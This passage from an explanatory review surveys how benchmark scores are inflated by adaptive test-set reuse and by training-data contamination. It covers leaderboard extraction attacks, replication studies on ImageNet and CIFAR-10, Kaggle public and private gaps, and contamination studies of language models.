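The Ladder may also explain why studies with fresh test sets have found little overfitting of this kind. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who react only to clear improvements over the best known score are in effect running the Ladder. The argument depends on a single best score, but language model benchmarks often cover many tasks, and users weight them differently.

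*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) examines what happens to the Ladder's protection in this case. In its set-up, each model has a loss between 0 and 1 on each of several criteria, and lower is better. A user chooses weights that add up to 1, and the leaderboard reports only the best weighted loss so far. A simple example has two criteria and three models, submitted in order.

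| Model | Loss on criterion 1 | Loss on criterion 2 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

For a user who cares only about the equally weighted average, B improves on A by 0.1 and C sets no record, so a Ladder publishes nothing about C. But for a user who cares only about criterion 2, C is the new best by 0.3. A leaderboard that serves both users has to publish something about all three models.

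A single score between 0 and 1 can improve by 1/48 at most 48 times. But for 36 criteria, Allouah and Duchi constructed a sequence of 4,096 models in which each one beats all the earlier ones by at least 1/48 under some weighting of the criteria. They call the length of the longest such sequence the *frontier capacity*, and it can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

An attacker can use such a sequence to extract information about the hidden test. The attacker adjusts each model's losses by an amount that depends on a random answer sheet's score on the hidden questions but is too small to change which model wins. Since the new model is the best under its weighting, the leaderboard has to report its loss, and the attacker can work out the adjustment from it. The attacker can then learn the scores of thousands of random sheets and combine the good ones by vote, even though the leaderboard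 publishes only record-setting results.

Allouah and Duchi's main theorem gives the smallest test set that can keep every reported best value accurate, using the best possible method of publishing. For a fixed error and a fixed chance of failure, the number of examples needed grows like

- log k for any fixed number of criteria
- √k once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k

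Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. At the √k rate, reporting only the best value no longer saves any data compared with answering k arbitrary questions about the test set. Publishing only the best model's name, without its score, does not help either. The theorem leaves the constants open, so the organizer of a benchmark with ten criteria cannot use it to work out how many submissions would be too many.

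The rate also depends on which comparisons the leaderboard allows. If users can rank models on one criterion at a time but cannot mix criteria, the √k rate applies only once the number of criteria is on the order of k rather than log k. Allouah and Duchi extend the Ladder to the Frontier Ladder, which records a model only if it beats all earlier ones by a margin under some allowed weighting, and adds noise to what it publishes. Its guarantee comes close to the theoretical minimum, but it requires more data to protect against the worst case and cannot avoid the √k rate.

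### Simulated attacks on four language model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi tested whether a simple attack would work on real data, using stored results from four collections of language model tests with five to ten criteria each. For each collection, they picked two strong models with different weaknesses and created thousands of routers, programs that send each question to one of the two models according to a random rule. Because the models' answers had already been graded, they could score each router without running the models again.

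They split the questions into a part that the attacker could use repeatedly and a part held out until the end. The attacker submitted 2,048 routers for LiveBench and 32,768 for each of the others, then built a final router by majority vote among the rules that had done well. Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of leaderboard:

- A single-score leaderboard publishes a router's average only if it sets a new record.
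- A multi-criteria leaderboard publishes a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one.

The table gives results from 250 random splits, with the multi-criteria leaderboard first in each pair. The gap is the largest difference during a run between the best published average and the best average on held-out questions. The table shows the gap that 90% of runs stayed below. A false winner is a final router that ranks first among the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

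| Benchmark | Routers with published scores | Gap, points | False winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 1,018 / 2.2 | 6.36 / 3.86 | 93.2% / 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 529 / 2.3 | 10.54 / 7.22 | 88.4% / 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 12,964 / 0.01 | 4.62 / 2.00 | 99.2% / 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 1,787 / 1.8 | 11.93 / 3.48 | 100% / 61.2% |
| Average | – | 8.36 / 4.14 | 95.2% / 48.5% |

The number of scores the attacker saw, shown in the first column, explains the other results. The attacker usually saw two or three routers' scores on the single-score leaderboard, but hundreds or thousands on the multi-criteria leaderboard. Every first place was false, because no final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any run.

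Some of the gap comes from chance differences between the two sets of questions rather than from reuse. On HELM Lite, the single-score leaderboard published almost nothing about the routers, so most of its 2.00-point gap must be due to chance. Large chance differences are likely on LiveBench too, because the reused part had only 204 questions. The difference between the two leaderboards' gaps is better evidence than either gap alone, and it was clearly above zero on all four benchmarks.

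Requiring a larger improvement before publishing anything reduces the problem. With a margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell to 66.8% on the multi-criteria leaderboard and 8.4% on the single-score one. Raising the margin further can hide real improvements.

Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this weakness affects ordinary development. Developers do not submit 32,768 random routers, and most are trying to build a better model rather than decode a test set. But many public leaderboards show every model's score on every task, which reveals more than either leaderboard in the simulation, and companies have strong commercial reasons to rank first. To find out, researchers would have to trace which task scores guided the design of later models, then check whether the resulting gains persist on new questions. The reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle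 do not show how common the problem is, because those benchmarks ranked models by a single score.

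## What fresh test sets and controlled experiments show about reuse

In theory, adaptive reuse can inflate a score by many points. To measure this inflation in practice, researchers have collected new test sets for old benchmarks, compared public and hidden scores from competitions, and deliberately tuned models on test sets. Most of these studies found far less inflation than the theoretical worst case.

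### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of much smaller pictures, they took 2,000 unused pictures from the collection that the original set came from, and two of the researchers labeled them using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they gathered Flickr photos uploaded in about the same years as the originals, paid online workers to pick out those that showed the right object, and kept 10,000.

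They then tested published models from about a decade of research. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the order of the models barely changed. The new scores closely followed a straight line:

- CIFAR-10: new score = 1.69 × old score − 72.7
- ImageNet: new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

A drop in accuracy could come from chance, harder images or years of reuse. Chance would typically shift a score on 10,000 images by no more than about one point, which is too little to explain the drop. Comparing older and newer models helps separate the other two causes. Newer models come after more rounds of trial and error on the same test set, so reuse should have inflated their scores most. If half of every gain had come from adapting to the old test images, newer models' lead over older ones would be about half as large on the new images. Instead, the best ImageNet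 model's lead over AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, grew from 26.4 points on the old images to 28.2 on the new ones.

Slopes above one might suggest that newer models are also better at coping with new images. But harder images can produce such slopes without any change of that kind. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount s, then

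new score = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old score) − s)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal probability. The same s costs a weak model more percentage points than a very accurate one. With s = 0.44, the formula gives these predictions for CIFAR-10:

| Model | Old score | New score | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model tested | 98.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
| Shake-Shake | 97.1 | 93.0 | 92.7 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 90.3 |
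| VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| Random features, an older method | 85.6 | 73.1 | 73.3 |

One number is enough to predict all five scores to within 0.6 points. If reuse had inflated the newer models' scores more than the older models' scores, the newer models would score lower than predicted.

The comparison would not reveal inflation from reuse if it raised every model's score by about the same amount, because the slope and the ranking of models would look the same. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ruling out such inflation would probably take a test set drawn at random from the same pool as the old one. These image studies also do not test for contamination.

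### How much of the ImageNet drop came from selecting the images

The choice of images had a large effect on the scores. Recht and colleagues recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who said it showed the right object, and built three test sets from the same candidates. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set for the images with the highest selection frequencies, but 11.8 points lower for images chosen to match the original set's selection frequencies. The main results use this matched set because it should have been the closest to the original.

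Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so the measured frequencies were noisy. Suppose eight of ten workers select a picture. If it comes from the unfiltered Flickr candidates, many of which are poor examples, it is fairly likely to be a mediocre picture that scored high by chance. An ImageNet picture with the same count had already passed an earlier selection, so it is more likely to be a good picture that scored low by chance. Matching the two counts therefore puts harder pictures into the new set.

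By Engstrom and colleagues' formula, if ten workers judged each picture, for example, the new set would be equivalent to a mixture of 71% correctly matched pictures and 29% unfiltered ones. More workers would reduce the unfiltered share but never remove it.

To measure the real effect, they had 40 workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, although the original measurements had put the new pictures two points ahead. They then estimated how the models would score on new pictures that were as easy to recognize as the old ones. Their estimates of the remaining drop became smaller as they corrected for more of the noise:

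| Method | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original comparison | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting by the new measurements | 5.7 points |
| The same, with a standard bias correction | 4.6 points |
| Statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 points (± 1.5) |

By the last estimate, the selection flaw accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. Reuse could account for some of the remaining 3.6 points, but so could other differences between the test sets. For example, the old pictures had passed two rounds of judging, years apart, and the workers may have applied slightly different standards each time.

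The correction also lowered the slope from 1.13 to 1.01 (± 0.09), which fits the explanation that harder images had raised it. With the corrected slope, a one-point gain on the old test set corresponded to a gain of about one point on new images. Even with a slope of 0.92, the bottom of that range, the best model's 26.4-point lead over AlexNet would shrink only to about 24 points.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

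Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of matching new images to old ones, because the public and private parts of the test set usually come from one random split. Competitors can adapt only to the public part during the contest. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

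The study's most detailed analysis covered the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In most of these, the average difference between public and private scores was within two points, and it was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, but all five had unusual test sets. One had a split that was not properly random, one had data from only seven people, and in the other three, the public or private part had only 90 to 209 examples.

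The largest competition received 35,247 submissions and had 249,344 public test examples. On a yes-or-no task of that size, Blum and Hardt's procedure, which combines random guesses by vote, would gain about 8 points. But in the competition, the public and private scores were nearly equal, even among the top 10% of submissions. In another of the four largest contests, the public scores of the top submissions were about one point too high.

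Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often random splits would produce gaps as large as those observed. In several large contests, large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions, and least common among teams' first submissions. Reuse would produce this pattern. But with hundreds of thousands of examples, even a tiny difference is statistically detectable, and the calculation treats submissions as independent although many teams use the same software.

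The study suggests 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. Its results may not apply fully to research benchmarks, because Kaggle competitors know that hidden examples will decide the ranking and so have a reason to avoid fitting the public ones. Researchers usually report the same test score they have been watching.

### Why reuse has done so little harm

One possible reason, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that researchers in effect follow the Ladder by reacting only to clear improvements. Two other possible reasons concern the models and the tasks.

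*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that they tend to get the same images wrong. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. For 27.8% of the images, all 66 models were right, and for 4.7%, all were wrong.

The usual limit on errors assumes that each additional model is a separate chance for a misleading score, but two identical models provide only one such chance, and two similar models provide little more than one. If a test set contains too many easy images, all the scores rise together and the ranking changes little.

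For a test set of 50,000 images and models of typical accuracy, the usual calculation guarantees, with 95% probability, that the scores of 257,397 models are all within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Taking the models' similarity into account raises that number about fourfold, provided the models are fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues also prove a better limit for models chosen using earlier test results, but it holds only if the possible models are similar enough, and the paper does not measure how much this protects a real benchmark.

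Having more classes also makes it harder for an attacker to raise a test score by combining lucky random answer sheets. On 50,000 yes-or-no questions, a random answer sheet gets 25,000 right on average, with a standard deviation of 112. If each question instead has 1,000 equally likely classes, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 7, so lucky sheets are only slightly better than unlucky ones.

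Feldman and colleagues' attack on ImageNet shows how much an attacker has to know to overcome the protection that many classes provide. Starting from an existing classifier's predictions alone gained 0.42 points. Concentrating on the 10,000 least certain images raised the gain to 1.44 points, and restricting each image to two labels raised it to 3. Having many classes cannot fully explain the absence of growing inflation, though, since CIFAR-10 has only ten and its results show no sign of it either.

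### Tuning directly on the test set

These studies observed what researchers had already done, so they could not compare the same models with and without reuse. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) made that comparison. Tuning on the same data used to report results is common because organizers often withhold the official test answers. ImageNet researchers, for example, usually report results on the validation images, and some also tune on them.

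They used eight models on each of five datasets: two image or signal recognition tasks and three language tasks. For each model, they repeated the following steps 30 times:

1. Divide the data at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Train the model with 30 randomly chosen hyperparameter settings.
3. Pick the setting with the best validation score and, separately, the one with the best test score.
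4. Subtract the first setting's test score from the second's.

This required training 36,000 models (5 × 8 × 30 × 30). The difference in step 4 is the inflation from tuning on the test set.

| Dataset | Task | Examples in total | Inflation, points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 2,767 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.8 |
| MNIST-1D | Recognize digit-like signals | 4,000 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.1 |
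| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 4,076 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.3 |
| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | 9,594 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classify small pictures | 60,000 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.1 |

Choosing settings on the test set generally inflated scores more on smaller datasets, where chance has a larger effect. On the fresh CIFAR-10 images from Recht and colleagues, settings chosen this way did no better than settings chosen on the validation set.

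When every model was tuned on the test set, the rankings hardly changed. Two pairs of neighboring models swapped places, with gaps of only 0.30 and 0.14 points between them. The best model stayed first on all five datasets. This kind of reuse raises all the scores by similar amounts, so comparing old and new test sets could miss it.

The results were very different when only one model was tuned on the test set. In that case, 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one rival that they trailed in a fair comparison. On RTE, RoBERTa beat a small DeBERTa model by 73.6 to 73.1 when both were tuned on validation data. If only DeBERTa had been tuned on the test set, it would have led by 74.7 to 73.6. Researchers who keep their test set separate are at a similar disadvantage when they compare their results with published scores from models tuned on the test set.

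Fregonara and colleagues describe the inflation as mild because, for 35 of the 40 models, it was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. That comparison understates its importance, because averaging over many runs reduces random variation but not a bias that always raises the score. The experiment also covers only one round of tuning with 30 independent settings. Researchers who use each result to choose the next setting, or who build on years of earlier papers, could produce more inflation.

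### Automated search

AI agents can now propose a change to a system, test it, keep it if the score rises and repeat this hundreds of times. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable the accepted changes are. They used a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to improve a program that predicts forest type from a table of measurements. The model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and every round used the same evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. The researchers called an accepted change false if it did not improve accuracy on another 50,000 examples kept out of the search.

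The table compares the results of five rules for accepting changes, averaged over 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples. The last column shows how much the evaluation set overstated the final improvement.

| Rule | Accepted per run | False | Real improvement | Overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the best change if it raises the score | 13.0 | 19% | 7.04 points | 0.43 |
| Elite, which keeps a group of good versions | 14.3 | 21% | 6.72 points | 0.47 |
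| Test each change at the 5% level | 6.4 | 2% | 6.45 points | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni: divide the 5% equally among all possible tests | 1.3 | 0% | 2.35 points | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0% | 7.02 points | 0.05 |

The highest rate of false acceptances was 20.7%, but the falsely accepted changes did little damage overall. The simplest rule improved the program as much as any other, and its final score was less than half a point too high. However, its acceptances are poor evidence of which individual changes worked.

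Adaptive reuse may not have caused all of these errors, because picking the largest of eight noisy gains would produce some false acceptances even with new examples in every round. The Bonferroni rule, which does not correct for adaptive choices, had no false acceptances either.

### How REUSE accepts a change

REUSE is Sun and colleagues' own method. It is designed so that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, every change accepted during the whole run is a real improvement. It has three parts.

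The language model may use a separate development set freely, but its only feedback from the evaluation set is which change, if any, REUSE accepted, with no scores.

REUSE applies a sign test only to examples where the old and new versions differ. Suppose the new version alone is right on 40 of them and the old version alone on 15. If the new version were no better, its chance of getting at least 40 of these 55 right would be at most the chance of at least 40 heads in 55 fair coin flips, about 0.05%. REUSE accepts a change only if this probability is below a threshold.

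**An error budget.** The threshold has to allow for every series of decisions that could have led to the current round. If REUSE has accepted p changes before round t, with K candidates per round, there are C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds out of t−1. Each history could have led the language model to propose different candidates. REUSE divides the total allowed error α among them, giving each comparison

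δ = α / [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

The factors t(t+1) and (p+1)(p+2) keep the total across all rounds and histories below α. The sign test uses part of δ, and a lower bound on the size of the improvement uses the rest.

With α = 5% and eight candidates, δ is 0.16% in the first round, so the change in the example could pass. By round 101, after three acceptances, there are about 83 million possible histories, and δ has fallen to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

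REUSE made no false acceptances with either size of evaluation set. With the larger set of 10,000 examples, it improved the program by 7.19 points, compared with 6.90 for the Bonferroni rule, so it had a large advantage only with the smaller set. A more lenient test probably doesn't explain that advantage, because REUSE's threshold is stricter than Bonferroni's for most of a long run. The way the search used the 20,000 development examples may have mattered more.

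The evidence comes from one table of data and a small language model from 2024. Stronger agents might find larger improvements, which are easier to confirm, or they might exploit an evaluation set more effectively when they can see its scores. The strict threshold would also be a problem on agent benchmarks, which are much smaller. Suppose two versions of an agent differ on 50 tasks out of 500. In round 101, after three acceptances, the new version would fail REUSE's test even if it won all 50, because the chance of a fair coin landing heads 50 times in a row, about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, is still above the threshold.

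## Test questions that leak into training data

Developers train language models on large parts of the web, where people post benchmark questions, answers and worked solutions. A model trained on these pages may answer from memory. This contamination can raise a score even if nobody has looked at the test set, unlike adaptive reuse, in which researchers raise scores by acting on earlier test results.

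### What can leak

| What the training data contains | How it can raise the score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | Gives little direct help, though another page may supply the answer |
| The question with its answer | The model can repeat the answer without solving the problem |
| A paraphrase of the question | The model can learn the answer or the method, and a search for the original wording will miss the leak |
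| A discussion of the solution | Supplies a missing idea, or a name that the grader expects |
| Near-identical tasks | Make the model better at this type of question, including questions that never leaked |

Training on tasks nearly identical to the test questions is a borderline case. It also improves performance on new questions of the same kind, so the score correctly measures a narrow skill. It is a mistake to treat that score as evidence of a broader ability, such as general reasoning. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call such narrow gains "shallow generalization" and use "soft contamination" for training on reworded test questions.

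### From exposure to inflation

Proof that a model has seen a question does not show that its score is too high. Suppose that a share e of the questions leaked, and that the leak raises the model's chance of answering each of them by h on average. The score is then too high by

inflation = e × h

If half of a test's questions leaked, perfect recall of them would add 5 points for a model that would otherwise have scored 90% (0.5 × 10) and 40 points for one that would have scored 20% (0.5 × 80). Their scores would become 95 and 60, halving the gap without changing the order. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which tests models on newly published text, likewise notes that overlap with training data affects models unequally and need not reorder a leaderboard.

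Most ways of detecting contamination provide evidence about e. Estimating h requires a comparison with questions that did not leak, or with a model that did not see the leaked ones.

### Searching the training data

Developers can search their training data for test questions. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a benchmark, and for GPT-4 it looked for matching strings of 50 characters. These searches find copies but miss most paraphrases and translations. Benchmark authors can also put a marker string, an unusual sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can filter out every document containing it. The filter misses questions that someone copied without the marker, and it misses the public websites that questions originally came from.

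Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data for test questions, but the developers of Olmo 3 published its training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched a 1% sample of the data from the first stage of training and all the data from later stages. They looked for training items similar in meaning to a test question, then had a language model judge whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test question. They found at least one such match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces.

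No single published filter removed more than 6.5% of these matches. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces matches and 0.6% of the MBPP matches. The test was somewhat unfair to the filters, because Olmo's developers had already cleaned the data and probably removed the most obvious copies. The definition of a match is also broad. One example pairs an MBPP exercise about flattening a nested list with an ordinary function that does this. Any large collection of Python code contains many such functions, and learning from them is hard to distinguish from learning to program.

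Even so, the cleaning missed some exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, in Olmo's reinforcement learning data. Olmo's developers had reported ZebraLogic scores and have since corrected the error.

### Asking a model to finish the question

Outsiders can test whether a model has memorized a question by showing it the beginning and checking whether it writes the rest word for word. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did this with several mathematics benchmarks in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). When they gave Qwen2.5-7B the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", it completed the original question, about powers of 2, and solved it correctly.

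The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the text.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Qwen model is older than the last two sets, so it could not have been trained on them. Minerva Math, which dates from 2022, shows that an old public benchmark does not always leave such traces.

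The result depends on how much of the problem the model is given. Given the first 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed three, probably because the last words of a competition problem are often easy to guess. The test also misses a model that has learned an answer from a paraphrase, or that remembers the answer but not the exact wording of the problem.

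In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (September 2025), Tu, Wu and colleagues applied the test to more models. Three Qwen models gave the correct answer to 58% to 60% of MATH-500 problems when given only the first 80% of the text. On AIME 2025, the figure was 0% to 3%.

Part of this contrast comes from difficulty. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also did far worse on AIME 2025 than on MATH-500 when given the whole problem. Exact completion of the text is better evidence of a leak, because a hard problem is not necessarily harder to recite. Tu and colleagues also checked whether Qwen models are generally good at completing questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B completed 23.1% and a Llama model 19.9%, a difference far too small to explain the mathematics results.

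In Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-run, LIMR improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025, and the leak is another possible explanation. LIMR's developers started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can complete six of the 2024 problems and none from 2025, so some of the gain may have come from better recall.

### Gains from random rewards

Leaked questions can also mislead researchers about how a training method works. Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen models at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong, while the same training did little for Llama models. Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Either the training helped Qwen recall leaked answers, or Qwen was good enough at mathematics to benefit from almost any training.

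They reproduced the effect on MATH-500 by giving each answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B a reward of 1 or 0 at random. They then built a clean test, RandomCalculation, by generating arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. They trained the model on 700 problems and held back another 300. On problems with 5 or 10 steps, rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model's results. Random rewards did not reliably improve them, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

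Much of the original gain also had a simpler cause, another weak baseline. The researchers had tested the untrained model with a chat format it had never learned, which lowered its score. Most of the apparent improvement only brought the model back to the level it had already reached without that format. A baseline lowered in this way would produce a gain even without a leak.

Wu and colleagues attribute the rest to a limit in GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards push it up and down about equally. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect. On balance, random rewards make such tokens even more likely. If the model has memorized an answer,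 the answer's tokens already have high probabilities, and training raises them further.

This mechanism would also strengthen correct answers that the model is confident about for reasons other than leakage. The clean test also differs from MATH-500 in content and scoring. It contains only arithmetic, and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers because the correct ones have many decimals. Unleaked competition problems would have been a closer comparison. There is strong evidence that MATH-500 leaked, but weaker evidence that the leak caused the gains from random rewards.

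### OpenAI's test of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a more active search for memorized material. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems from public code repositories, where anyone can read the fix. For each problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the problem description, the original fix and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. One language model graded how much specific information the questioned model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to it. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the clearest cases by hand.

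GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced original fixes or task descriptions for some problems. GPT-5.2 was shown part of a task description and wrote the exact condition that the original fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem's description and fix when given only its identification number.

These examples prove that the models were exposed to some tasks, but OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model could reproduce or how much exposure raised its score. OpenAI's evidence that exposure helped comes from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them nearly impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description never asks for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the Django software had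 introduced it.

If the model solved all 31 tasks only because of exposure, then exposure added 6.2 percentage points to its score on the 500 problems. The effect could be larger, because exposure may also have helped on other tasks. But a programmer who had read Django's release notes would also know about `edit_only`, and such knowledge is useful in real work. The example also shows that a leak can help a model pass a faulty test, because a test that checks for something the task never mentioned requires outside knowledge.

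OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. To support this, it would need to show that models improved more on leaked tasks than on equally hard tasks that had not leaked. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its search found fewer and milder leaks and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

### Comparing old and new questions

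Comparing models' scores on old questions with their scores on new ones of equal difficulty gives a direct estimate of inflation. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The new problems matched the old ones in number of steps and size of answers.

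The researchers checked in several ways that the new problems matched the old ones from GSM8k. Shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Other people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models from before GSM8k's release also scored about the same on both sets, and they could not have been trained on the old problems, so prior exposure could not have raised their scores.

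Some newer models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. A score of 70% on 1,205 questions has a standard error of 1.3 points, so chance does not easily explain drops of this size. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower, and so did many little-known models that ranked high on a public leaderboard. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.6. This suggests that memorization contributed to the drops, though other differences between the models must also matter.

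The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data better, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues prefer the second explanation because Mistral's largest model had no drop while its smaller ones did, and Mistral seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one model. Even models with large drops could solve many new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of GSM1k.

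A comparison like this can miss gains from training on similar problems. If developers train a model on thousands of such word problems, it will do better on both sets, and the gap between them may stay at zero.

### Leaking questions on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of a leak by adding test questions to a model's training data and comparing that model with an uncontaminated one. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch on data containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set.

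With ten or fewer copies of the test in their training data, the models solved hardly any more problems than uncontaminated models did. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. But even a single copy made the test solutions much more predictable to most of the models, so a model can show clear signs of exposure without solving more problems.

The high scores came from recitation. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models solved almost none of them, just like the clean ones. Reciting a long solution is fragile. A model with a 99% chance of picking the right token at each step will recite a 15-token solution correctly 86% of the time but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, while it roughly halved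 the scores of models that had seen ten copies or fewer.

These numbers are hard to apply to large models. For the 344-million-parameter model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, a far larger share than they would in a collection of trillions of tokens. Training on more fresh text weakened the effect of the leak, but larger models in the experiment gained more from the same number of copies. None of these models could solve MATH problems without a leak, so the experiment does not show how much a leak would help a model that can already solve most of the problems.

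Spiesberger and colleagues studied models that already had some skill. They further trained Olmo 3 on versions of half of a benchmark's questions, with solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, then tested it on both halves. The table shows percent accuracy on MBPP and on MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries.

| Extra training | MuSR, seen half | MuSR, unseen half | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half |
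|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | – | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Reworked versions | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 65.3 to 68.6 | – | 48.8 |

On MBPP, exact copies of test questions helped mostly with the questions the model had seen, as expected from memorization. On MuSR, they helped equally with seen and unseen questions. The model had learned how to solve this type of puzzle, perhaps partly from Claude's solutions, so testing it on new MuSR questions would not have revealed the effect.

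It is less clear whether the new skill extends to other tests. Accuracy on a related set of detective stories did not rise, but Olmo scored close to chance on that test. Training on reworked MBPP exercises raised the score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model had learned something useful beyond MBPP.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a smaller amount of contamination, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworked MuSR questions, four for each question in the seen half. After ten passes through this data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than models trained without the MuSR questions. For Olmo, part of the gap arose because the model trained without those questions got worse during training.

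The researchers call this dose realistic, but they derived it from matches for MBPP, whose exercises resemble a lot of everyday code. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data. The experiment shows that a modest amount of targeted training can add about ten points, but it does not estimate how inflated any released model's score is.

### Developers' own checks

Developers can check for leaked test questions by both searching their training data and testing the finished model. Anthropic described several such checks in the system card, or report, that it published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

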